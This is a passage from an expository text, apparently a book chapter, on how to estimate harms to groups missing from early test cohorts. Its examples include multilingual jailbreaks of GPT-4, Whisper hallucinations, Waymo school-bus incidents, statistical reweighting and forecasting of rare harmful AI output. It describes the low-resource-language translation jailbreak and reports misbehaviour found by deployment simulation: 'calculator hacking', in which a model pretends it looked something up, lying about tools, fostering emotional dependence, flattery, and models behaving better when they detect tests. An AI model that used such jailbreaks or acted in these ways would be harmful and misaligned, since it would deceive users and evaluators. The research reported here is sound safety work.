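In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used software to translate 520 harmful requests into other languages and to translate GPT-4's answers back. GPT-4 complied with about 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in several less common languages would have succeeded with 79%. An English-speaking criminal can use the same translation software, so such an attack can also harm people who don't speak Zulu.

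Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 unsafe questions in many languages without trying to trick them. The models gave harmful answers about three times as often in less common languages as in common ones. An ordinary user who asks in Bengali about a dangerous way to lose weight may therefore get instructions where an English speaker would get a warning.

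These figures describe models from 2023, and the rates for current models could be far lower, but an overall rate can still hide a high rate in one language. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests in English and 53% in Zulu, and one harmful request in 200 is in Zulu. The overall rate is then 1.26%, and a developer who saw it rise from 1% might not investigate. Counting Zulu requests separately would make the problem obvious after about ten of them.

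### Dialects and speech impairments

Speech recognition has a similar gap among speakers of one language. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, probably because the developers had trained them on too little speech from Black Americans.

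Whether those errors do harm depends on how the transcript is used. A person dictating a shopping list sees the mistake and corrects it, but a patient whose doctor relies on automatic notes may never read them. The same error rate can therefore be dangerous in a hospital even if it is only a nuisance at home.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recognition system, Whisper, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In about 1% of recordings, Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions contained something potentially harmful, such as violence or a false claim about a person. Inventions appeared in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others.

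Silence was the likely trigger, since people with aphasia pause for longer and Whisper tended to fill long pauses with text. The gap between the two groups is modest, and a fluent speaker who stops to think may also get invented sentences. Word error rate, the usual measure of quality, counts an invented sentence as a handful of wrong words, so a developer who looked only at that rate would give a made-up threat the same weight as a few misheard place names.

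### Where driverless cars start

The first riders of a driverless taxi are volunteers. In 2017 Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, invited people around Phoenix, Arizona, to apply. Who rides has little effect on how often the car crashes, so for measuring crash rates the early cohort is the sample of streets, hours and weather in which the car drives. The company selects that sample when it decides where to operate.

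Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin, Texas, in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. By the end of 2025 the company was planning tests in cities such as Philadelphia and St. Louis (Education Week, 2026). Waymo started freeway rides later than rides on city streets, and by November 2026 it offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

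Starting self-driving cars in sunny cities is sensible because they meet fewer hazards while the software is new. But a good record there is little evidence of how they will drive on ice. Waymo acknowledges that none of the cities in its safety comparison gets much snow.

Patients who distrust a new drug can refuse it, but pedestrians, cyclists, road workers and children getting off a school bus have to share the road with driverless cars whether or not they trust them. They are exposed from the first day, when only a few hundred people may have signed up to ride.

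Crash statistics can include bystanders. Waymo counts any crash that involved one of its driverless cars and injured anyone, inside or outside the car. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance in the same cities. Its cars had about 183, or 82% fewer. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and nine injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

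The IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police. The second figure varied by city, with 76% fewer such crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin result is based on few miles and may be due to chance. Waymo has more recently reported 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin.

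This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where the cars mostly drive, but it has gaps besides snow. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, so if a van swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, the crash doesn't count. The human figures leave out such crashes too. Waymo also says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. The comparison covers only surface streets because the cars have driven too few miles on freeways.

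### School buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers in every state must stop. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stay stopped for such a bus. In October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, opened an investigation.

The incident prompted Austin's school district to review footage from its buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that Waymo cars had been passing stopped buses illegally since the first week of classes in August. By early December the district knew of 20 cases, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The cars would slow down or stop for a bus, then drive on too soon.

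Two of the five ways of missing a harm apply. The fault appeared only near a stopped bus on a school day, which is a tiny part of a taxi's driving. It also went unmeasured, because none of the passes caused a collision and so none appeared in the crash statistics. The school district's cameras recorded the passes, but nobody looked for them in the footage until there was a reason to. Los Angeles's school district told Education Week that it had no documented incidents, which could mean that the cars drove better there or that nobody had checked the footage as thoroughly.

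Waymo updated its software by 17 November and said that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined the Austin district's request to suspend service around schools. In December Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles for the update.

On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. The empty car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out.

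As in the study by Bean and colleagues, the problem arose in the interaction between a machine and a person. A test of the driving software alone would have shown that the car stopped and sent a sensible question. The safety researcher Philip Koopman concluded that the recall had not completely fixed the problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers could still be true. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, and the NTSB's account gives no sign that any of them was driverless. Testing the claim would require counting how often Waymo cars encounter a stopped bus as well as how often they pass one. Twenty passes in 500 encounters would be alarming, while 20 in 50,000 would probably be far better than human drivers do. But even a low rate deserves a fix, because all the cars run nearly the same software and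 can repeat each other's mistakes.

### Freeway construction zones

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that one had tried to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the lanes behind them. The order covers passenger service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

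Freeway construction zones pose different risks from city driving. Cones and temporary signs replace the usual lanes, sometimes overnight, and the people at risk are workers on foot. Mistakes are also more dangerous at freeway speeds, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. A car at 65 miles an hour has almost five times the energy it has at 30.

This was another failure to cover the right conditions, but not entirely a surprise, because Waymo had already halted freeway rides once in 2026 over safety problems. By November the company and the regulator had good evidence of a fault, so the main question was whether Waymo had done enough about it before continuing.

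### Can a good average hide a serious fault?

Waymo's incidents involving school buses and construction zones are compatible with its injury figures. In Austin, its cars had about 11 injury crashes in 21 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 68. If one of the cars that passed a school bus had hit a child, the total would have been 12 and the reduction would have fallen only from 84% to 82%, but most people would consider the record much worse.

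Crash data can miss a fault that appears only in a rare setting, even if it makes the cars much more dangerous than human drivers there. Suppose Waymo's comparison did include freeways, and one mile in 10,000, or about 27,000 of the 271 million miles, ran through a construction zone. At the average human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, people would have about 0.1 injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous there, they would have about one on average, with a 36% chance of none.

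Injury crashes are too rare to reveal such a fault early. It is better to count the errors that can lead to injuries, such as driving past a barrier or a stop arm. If the cars entered one in every 50 closed lanes they met, a company would probably see several cases in the first few hundred closures, long before anyone was hurt. Regulators don't have the figures to do this for the whole industry. The IIHS notes that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and that Waymo is unusual in publishing its mileage voluntarily.

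The average still matters when deciding how to respond to a fault. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting until they are nearly perfect. If Waymo had withdrawn all its cars because of the construction zones, some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who have more than five times as many injury crashes on city streets. California's order avoided most of that added risk by banning the cars only from freeways, where Waymo had not yet shown that they were safer than people.

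## Estimating harm in people the early cohort left out

Waymo could not have worked out from its record on city streets how its cars would behave in a freeway construction zone. A developer whose early cohort left something out can collect the missing data or try to estimate the harm from the data it already has. Estimation is quicker and exposes nobody else to the product. How well it works depends largely on whether the cohort included too few of the people at risk or none.

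### Giving some testers more weight

Suppose the thermostat company has tested its software on 10,000 people, 2% of whom are over 80. Of the million customers still waiting for it, 10% are over 80. The company knows which testers fell ill because their bedrooms were too cold.

| | Over 80 | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Testers who fell ill | 10 | 49 | 59 |
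| Customers still waiting | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Customers per tester (the weight) | 500 | 91.8 | |
| Forecast illnesses | 5,000 | 4,500 | 9,500 |

If the company ignores age, it will apply the testers' overall rate of 0.59% to a million customers and expect 5,900 illnesses, which is 3,600 too few. To correct the forecast, it can let each tester stand for a number of customers of similar age. Each tester over 80 stands for 500 customers, so the ten in that group who fell ill count as 5,000 illnesses.

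Statisticians call these figures inverse-odds weights. If p is the probability that a person with certain traits is in the cohort, the weight is

(1 − p) / p

For people over 80, the odds of being a tester are 200 to 100,000, or 1 to 500, so the inverse odds are 500.

Standardisation is another method that gives the same answer. The company works out the illness rate in each age group, 5% and 0.5%, and multiplies it by the number of waiting customers in that group.

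With two groups, the choice between weighting and standardisation doesn't matter. But if the company has to account for age, illness, insulation and heating habits together, most combinations of traits will include only a few testers, and it will need a statistical model to fill the gaps. Weighting then relies on a model of who joins the cohort, while standardisation relies on a model of who gets hurt. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* also describes "doubly robust" methods, which use both models and give the right answer in large samples if either one is correct.

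That tutorial applies the methods to a trial of heart surgery in which many eligible patients had refused random assignment. Among the 731 who took part and had complete records, 17.4% of those assigned to surgery died within ten years, compared with 20.4% of those assigned to drugs alone. For the 955 who refused, the methods gave estimates of 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points for the reduction in deaths from surgery, instead of 3.0. All these estimates had wide margins of error, and the correction was small because the two groups were similar.

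Researchers can check directly whether weighting makes a trial's participants resemble the wider population, but only on recorded traits. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* describes this check for a trial in Zambia and South Africa. Researchers weighted the participants to match survey samples from those countries and compared the two groups' traits before and after weighting.

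### What has to be true

Reweighting requires coverage, and it also requires that testers face the same average risk as other people with the same recorded traits. The company can't confirm the second condition from its testers' data. An 85-year-old who volunteers to try new heating software is probably fitter than most people that age. If the illness rate among the others is 10% instead of 5%, the true total is 14,500, and a forecast adjusted for age will still be 5,000 too low.

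Sometimes a developer has measured an important trait in the cohort but not in the wider population. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* presents methods for showing how much the estimate then depends on the unknown figure. Suppose 3% of testers have heart disease, which adds 4 percentage points to a person's risk of illness, and the company guesses that between 5% and 15% of customers have it. In the simplest version, the correction is the difference in shares multiplied by the extra risk. It comes to between 0.08 and 0.48 percentage points, or 800 to 4,800 more illnesses per million customers. A range that wide may be reason enough for the company to find out how many of its customers have heart disease.

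The choice of traits also matters. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the doctors can average the age-specific effects using New York's ages:

effect in New York = sum of (effect at each age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

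Now suppose nobody recorded age, but the researchers did record language skill, which tends to improve with age and has no influence on the treatment. It is tempting to use skill in the formula instead. Say half the people in each city are old, and the treatment helps old people by 10 points and young people by 2, so the true average is 6 in both places. In Los Angeles half the people are skilled, and 80% of the skilled are old, compared with 20% of the unskilled. The average effect is therefore 8.4 points among skilled people and 3.6 among unskilled people. If New Yorkers learn languages younger, so that 80% of them are skilled, the formula gives

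(0.8 × 8.4) + (0.2 × 3.6) = 7.4

The correction has created an error where there was none. If New Yorkers were more skilled because they were older, some correction would be needed. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that an analyst can't distinguish these two situations from the recorded data, and so has to know why the populations differ. The thermostat company would face this problem if it used the app's large-text setting as a stand-in for age, because customers may use large text for other reasons.

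The simple formula also fails when the product changes the trait used for weighting. A chatbot company that weights testers by their hours of use will misestimate harm if the new version makes people use it for longer.

### When a few people carry the whole estimate

Suppose only two of the 10,000 thermostat testers are over 80, so that each represents 50,000 customers. If the true illness rate at that age is 5%, there is a 90% chance that neither falls ill, in which case the company will forecast about 4,500 illnesses, all among younger customers. If one does fall ill, it will forecast about 54,500. The true figure is 9,500, and no possible test result would produce a forecast close to it.

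A standard formula converts a weighted cohort into the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With 200 testers over 80, the 10,000 testers are worth about 7,500. With two, they are worth about 200.

*Extending inferences* measures this instability in simulated trials. People who would benefit most from a treatment were much more likely to join, so the plain trial result was too high. The table shows each method's typical error (root mean square, calculated from the published bias and variance) when 200 or 1,000 of the 2,000 people took part. For scale, the average effect across all 2,000 was 1.

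| Method | 200 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result, uncorrected | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Inverse-odds weights | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Standardisation | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Doubly robust | 0.39 | 0.17 |

In the smaller trials, weighting removed nearly all the bias but added so much random error that the typical estimate was further from the truth than the unadjusted one. Standardisation did best, but its model in the simulations had exactly the right form, which nobody can count on with real data.

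Analysts often limit the largest weights. *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control* applied results from a trial in older adults to ordinary patients, and raised any predicted chance of inclusion below 1% to 1%. This makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. Under a similar rule, no thermostat tester could represent more than about 100 customers, so the two testers over 80 would represent 200 people instead of 100,000. The forecast would look precise but would reflect younger customers almost entirely.

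### When a group is missing

If no tester is over 80, the company can still make a forecast, but it has to get the figure for people over 80 from a source other than the test.

*Transportability without positivity* tests the options on a trial in which people received a text message offering either a home testing kit for sexually transmitted infections or a visit to a clinic. The researchers kept only the 1,016 men. Of the men offered a kit, 53% got tested, compared with 21% of those offered a visit. The researchers then used the men's data to try to predict the results at an invented clinic where 57% of patients were women. They could check their predictions because the original trial had included women.

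One option is to forecast for men only, which is honest but doesn't help the clinic decide what to offer women. Another is to leave sex out of the calculation, which treats the men as stand-ins for women. The researchers prefer to add a separate model for women, based on outside evidence such as other trials or experts' judgement, with a range of plausible values instead of a single guess. They argue that the simpler options are no more cautious, because using the men's result for everyone assumes with complete certainty that women respond the same way.

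The range can be very wide. Under one set of guesses, each adjustment for women could move the log-odds of getting tested by up to 2 in either direction. A single adjustment of that size would turn the men's 53% into 13% or 89%. The combined approach answered the original question accurately when the outside information was good, but in the most favourable version that information came from the trial's own data on women, which the researchers had set aside. The exercise therefore shows that the arithmetic works, but not how good the guesses would be for a new product.

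### From 900 requests to 90,000

A cohort can also have the right mix of people but be too small to reveal a rare failure. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't forecast it. Jones and colleagues' method can forecast rare failures in language models because it extracts more information from each test.

Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses 999 times may succeed on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call a request's chance of producing a particular bad answer its elicitation probability. Two requests may both fail to produce that answer in a test, even though one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it and the other 1 in a billion. A developer learns much more from those probabilities than from the two failures.

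The forecast takes four steps:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability, p, of every test request.
2. Convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier requests.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −ln p for the riskiest request by the same number, which is 1.5 in this invented example. The last two rows are forecasts.

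| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 90 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 9,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 90,000 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model look safer than it is.

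Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. This is quick to calculate, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test that counted whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that test requests and later ones come from the same distribution, so 900 requests written by engineers can forecast only what would happen with 90,000 requests from engineers. They provide no information about a frightened teenager who phrases things in a way no engineer would. Jones and colleagues warn that attackers adapt their requests to the model. They also suggest drawing test requests from past use or a small beta test, but a beta test full of enthusiasts would skew the forecast.

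### Measuring very rare answers

Estimating a tiny probability by asking the same question over and over is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made it cheaper with importance sampling, which is closely related to reweighting. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers much more often, collected answers from this unsafe version, and gave each one a weight:

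weight = probability of the answer from the normal model / probability of the answer from the unsafe model

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the normal one to give an answer, that answer gets a weight of one thousandth. The weighted average estimates how often the normal model would do harm. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The coverage condition here is that the unsafe model must have some chance of giving every answer the normal one could give.

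Testing each request only once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small models without trying to trick them. One version of Llama gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when the researchers repeated each request 10,000 times.

The wording of a request also greatly affected the chance of a harmful answer. Another model rewrote each request in 25 ways that kept its meaning. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a rewrite raised the chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. People from different backgrounds word the same question differently, so testers who all write alike could easily miss a failure that other users trigger by accident.

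Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so rewrites of the same question could appear in both groups. As with Jones and colleagues, the later requests were new examples of a familiar kind. The experiments also used fairly small models that answered one message at a time, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which most people outside the developer don't have.

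### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an existing product has a much better source of test requests, namely what its users have already typed. In deployment simulation, it replays past conversations through an unreleased model to estimate how often that model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's version, which has five steps:

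1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grading model check every reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
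5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It looks at 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from lying about tools to encouraging emotional dependence. OpenAI removed identifying details from the conversations before using them.

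Models can often recognise artificial tests and may behave better as a result. The replay also reduces this problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labelled almost all the conventional tests correctly.

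### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the method could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the replay correctly predicted the direction in 92% of cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 54%.

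Those percentages represent 12 and 7 of 13 cases. Three of the six misses by the old test, which used difficult prompts, concerned extremism. That test had found no extremism failures in any model, so it predicted no change. The replay's lead is much narrower when small changes are included, since it was right in 20 of 27 cases and the old test in 16.

Predicting the actual rate is harder. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is good for events that mostly occur fewer than 100 times in 100,000 replies. For GPT-5.4, though, the replay came closer than simply assuming no change from the previous model's rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better.

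The replay did beat that simple forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers care most about these cases but can't identify them before release. When the replay predicts a large rise, they don't yet know whether the rise is real or an error in the simulation.

The replay's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a better guess. Still, the replay can reveal a problem even when it estimates the rate badly. It would have revealed calculator hacking before the behaviour first appeared, in GPT-5.1, if OpenAI had been using the method then.

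Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated product and the real one. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, the results still didn't match its real behaviour. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will type. The team had already improved theirs once, after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the real results, so the final forecasts were blind but not made entirely in advance.

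Two kinds of misbehaviour matter especially to vulnerable users, and the replay underestimated both. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The replay predicted a slight fall in emotional dependence, but the rate more than doubled. The error for delusions could be partly due to chance, because a replay of 200,000 conversations would contain only about six cases at a rate of 3.1 per 100,000.

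### Conversations the replay leaves out

OpenAI's replay used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It also left out:

- Temporary Chats
- conversations with file attachments
- use by OpenAI's own employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- Codex, the coding agent
- use through the API, which lets other companies build products on OpenAI's models

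The replay can't include Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, or API traffic, however many other conversations OpenAI adds. A man who is ashamed of his thoughts may well choose a Temporary Chat, a patient who wants her test results explained may attach them as a file, and a teenager may be using a companion app that reaches the model through the API. The replay also can't include people who haven't started using ChatGPT yet.

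Even for people in the early cohort, estimates depend on when the data were collected. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI adjusts its products after release. They suggest using the most recent conversations available.

Replaying conversations can also miss very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. If a chatbot handled a billion conversations a month, that failure would happen about 100 times in that month.

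Agents that use tools are harder to replay than chatbots. An unreleased coding agent can't safely repeat an old task on live systems because it might delete something. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. At first, a model comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to online services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

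### What one reply can't show

The replay changes only one reply, and the user never gets to answer it. Suppose a man told a chatbot every night that his colleagues were plotting against him. The old model suggested innocent explanations, and after a week he dropped the subject. In the replay, the new model answers one of his messages after reading all the old model's calming replies, and the grader sees one slightly too agreeable answer. After release, the new model agrees with him from the first night. He comes back with more evidence, and a month later their conversation is unlike any in OpenAI's records.

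The new model creates this gap in coverage. The replay can include very long conversations, but only ones that the old model helped to write. The replay would probably have caught the blatant flattery of the GPT-4o update, if a grader had been looking for it, because the flattery was visible in a single reply. It is much less suited to detecting dependence that builds up over months.

Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments, which is a fair reason to keep the method simple for misbehaviour such as inventing facts. But their graders judged only the final reply in each conversation, so the comparison is weak evidence about harm that accumulates. Even a perfect grader would measure only what the model wrote, not whether the man stopped sleeping or seeing his friends.

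### A public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations.

WildChat is therefore an old, opt-in cohort. People who agree to have their conversations published are less likely to discuss an affair or a suicide plan, and nobody in 2023 was asking for the kinds of help that newer models made possible. The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

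That is accurate enough for an outsider to notice a large problem or compare two companies' models on the same conversations, but too imprecise to check a developer's claim that a rate has fallen by a third. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which helps graders detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for such misbehaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though that difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also work less well for other companies' chatbots, because the researchers checked it only against ChatGPT.

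### Simulated vulnerable users

A developer can study people missing from every record by having a second language model play the user. An engineer might instruct it to act as a lonely 15-year-old who has barely slept for a week, let it exchange 300 messages with the new chatbot, and have clinicians read the conversation. This exposes no real child to the chatbot, and the conversation can last as long as the engineer likes.

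Angell and colleagues propose using simulated users to extend their method to longer conversations, though they have not yet tried it. The simulator would supply the probability of each possible next message, given everything said so far. The estimate of harm would be only as accurate as those probabilities, and a company whose cohort included no 15-year-olds has no data of its own to check them against. Like the clinic with no data on women, it should use outside evidence and try a range of plausible behaviour instead of a single simulated persona.

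Clinicians can usefully check whether a single simulated message sounds like something a patient would write, but predicting how a particular patient would respond to the two-hundredth reply is much harder. For a stricter test, a researcher can take a real conversation, hide the person's next message, have the simulator write one, and see whether readers can tell the two apart. OpenAI's imitation tools passed a test of this kind, but only after the imitator had received detailed records of the original sessions, and no such records exist for a group that has never used the product.

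In Bean and colleagues' experiment on medical advice, simulated patients poorly predicted the behavior of even healthy adults following a script. People in a crisis may be harder still to simulate, because they may joke, lie, change the subject or stop replying.

Getting one trait of the simulated character wrong can change the result a lot. Suppose a chatbot responds well to 95% of teenagers who mention self-harm openly and to 40% of those who only hint at it. If 90% of the simulated teenagers are open about it, the chatbot will appear to respond well about 90% of the time. If only 30% of real teenagers are that open, the true figure is about 57%. The engineer can instruct the simulator to be more guarded, but then the result will depend largely on the engineer's guess about how guarded real teenagers are.

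Simulated users are more useful for finding failures and comparing versions than for estimating how many people will be harmed. If the old version of a chatbot goes along with a simulated user's delusion in 5 conversations out of 200 and the new version does so in 40, the company has good reason to delay the release, even if the simulated user is only roughly realistic. To estimate how many people would be harmed, the company would also need to know how many of its real users behave like the simulated one and how such conversations affect them, neither of which it can learn from a simulation.

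## Choosing the early cohort and deciding when to widen access

The makers of the fasting app can't learn from simulated users how many insulin users will faint, so at some point they have to choose real people to try it. They could draw 10,000 of their future users at random. They could fill quotas so that the cohort matches the exposed population in age, illness and other known traits. They could oversample, enrolling insulin users at a rate far above their share of the population. Or they could begin with robust people and admit insulin users in later steps.

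### Four ways to pick 10,000 people

As before, 1% of the app's 100 million future users take insulin, and the app injures 1 in 500 of those users and 1 in a million of the rest. The last column applies the rule of three to the insulin users in each cohort.

| Design | Insulin users | Expected number harmed in the test | Chance of seeing any harm | Upper bound for insulin users if none of them faints |
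|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | About 100 | 0.2 | 19% | 3% |
| Matched by quota | Exactly 100 | 0.2 | 19% | 3% |
| Oversampled | 3,000 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| Robust people first (opening step) | 0 | 0.01 | 1% | No bound |

A random sample gives the best protection against traits that nobody has thought of. If a gene variant makes fasting dangerous, the sample will include people who have it in roughly their true proportion, even if the company has never heard of the variant. But a random sample is slow to reveal harm to small groups, and the healthy volunteer effect makes it hard to obtain.

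Quotas add little in a cohort this large, since a random 10,000 would nearly always include between 70 and 130 insulin users. They help more in small pilots. A random group of 100 has a 37% chance of including no insulin users, while a quota guarantees one. But a matched cohort can look more representative than it is. For example, the 100 insulin users who fill a quota by answering an advertisement may check their blood sugar far more often than most insulin users do.

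Oversampling is the quickest way to learn about a group the company already suspects is at risk. Starting with healthy people protects everyone else from faults that affect all users alike. If a bug made one user in 100 faint, the company would discover it among 10,000 healthy people before any insulin users opened the app. But starting with healthy people provides no information about risks specific to insulin users, so the company learns about those last.

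### What oversampling costs

Raw results from an oversampled cohort give a badly wrong forecast. Six injuries among 10,000 people would scale up to 60,000 among 100 million. Reweighting corrects this. Each of the 3,000 insulin users in the cohort represents 333 future users, so the six injuries become 6 × 333, or about 2,000, which is the true number for that group. The remaining 100 or so injuries, among people who don't take insulin, are too rare to detect in any cohort of this size.

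The estimate is still rough because it rests on six cases, and its 95% range runs from about 700 to 4,400 injuries. The company also learns less about everyone else, because it has tested 7,000 of them instead of 9,900. For a fault that affects all users equally, the reweighted cohort is only as informative as a random sample of about 7,100 people.

The larger drawback is that the test puts about six people in hospital, when a random cohort would probably have harmed nobody. Some of that harm would have happened anyway. If all 3,000 had installed the app after an ordinary release, about six of them would have fainted without being monitored. The test adds harm for people who would never have used the app or would have waited until someone else had found the fault.

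The company can limit the harm by enrolling insulin users in batches. Suppose the app is much worse than expected and makes one insulin user in ten faint. About 300 people will faint if all 3,000 start on the same day, but only about ten if the company starts with 100 and waits a week before enrolling more. It could also give each person a glucose monitor with an alarm, so that they can eat before they faint. The company could then count dangerously low readings as well as hospital visits. Low readings are more common than fainting, so a smaller cohort would be enough to detect a problem.

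Pink Sheet's *Diversity Enrichment* reports that draft FDA guidance also allows trials to oversample some groups, enrolling them in greater numbers than their share of the population. The FDA told the publication that it would not run statistical tests on those groups. The extra participants would therefore help doctors describe how a group responds, but a worrying difference wouldn't automatically count against the drug.

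### Starting with robust people and moving on

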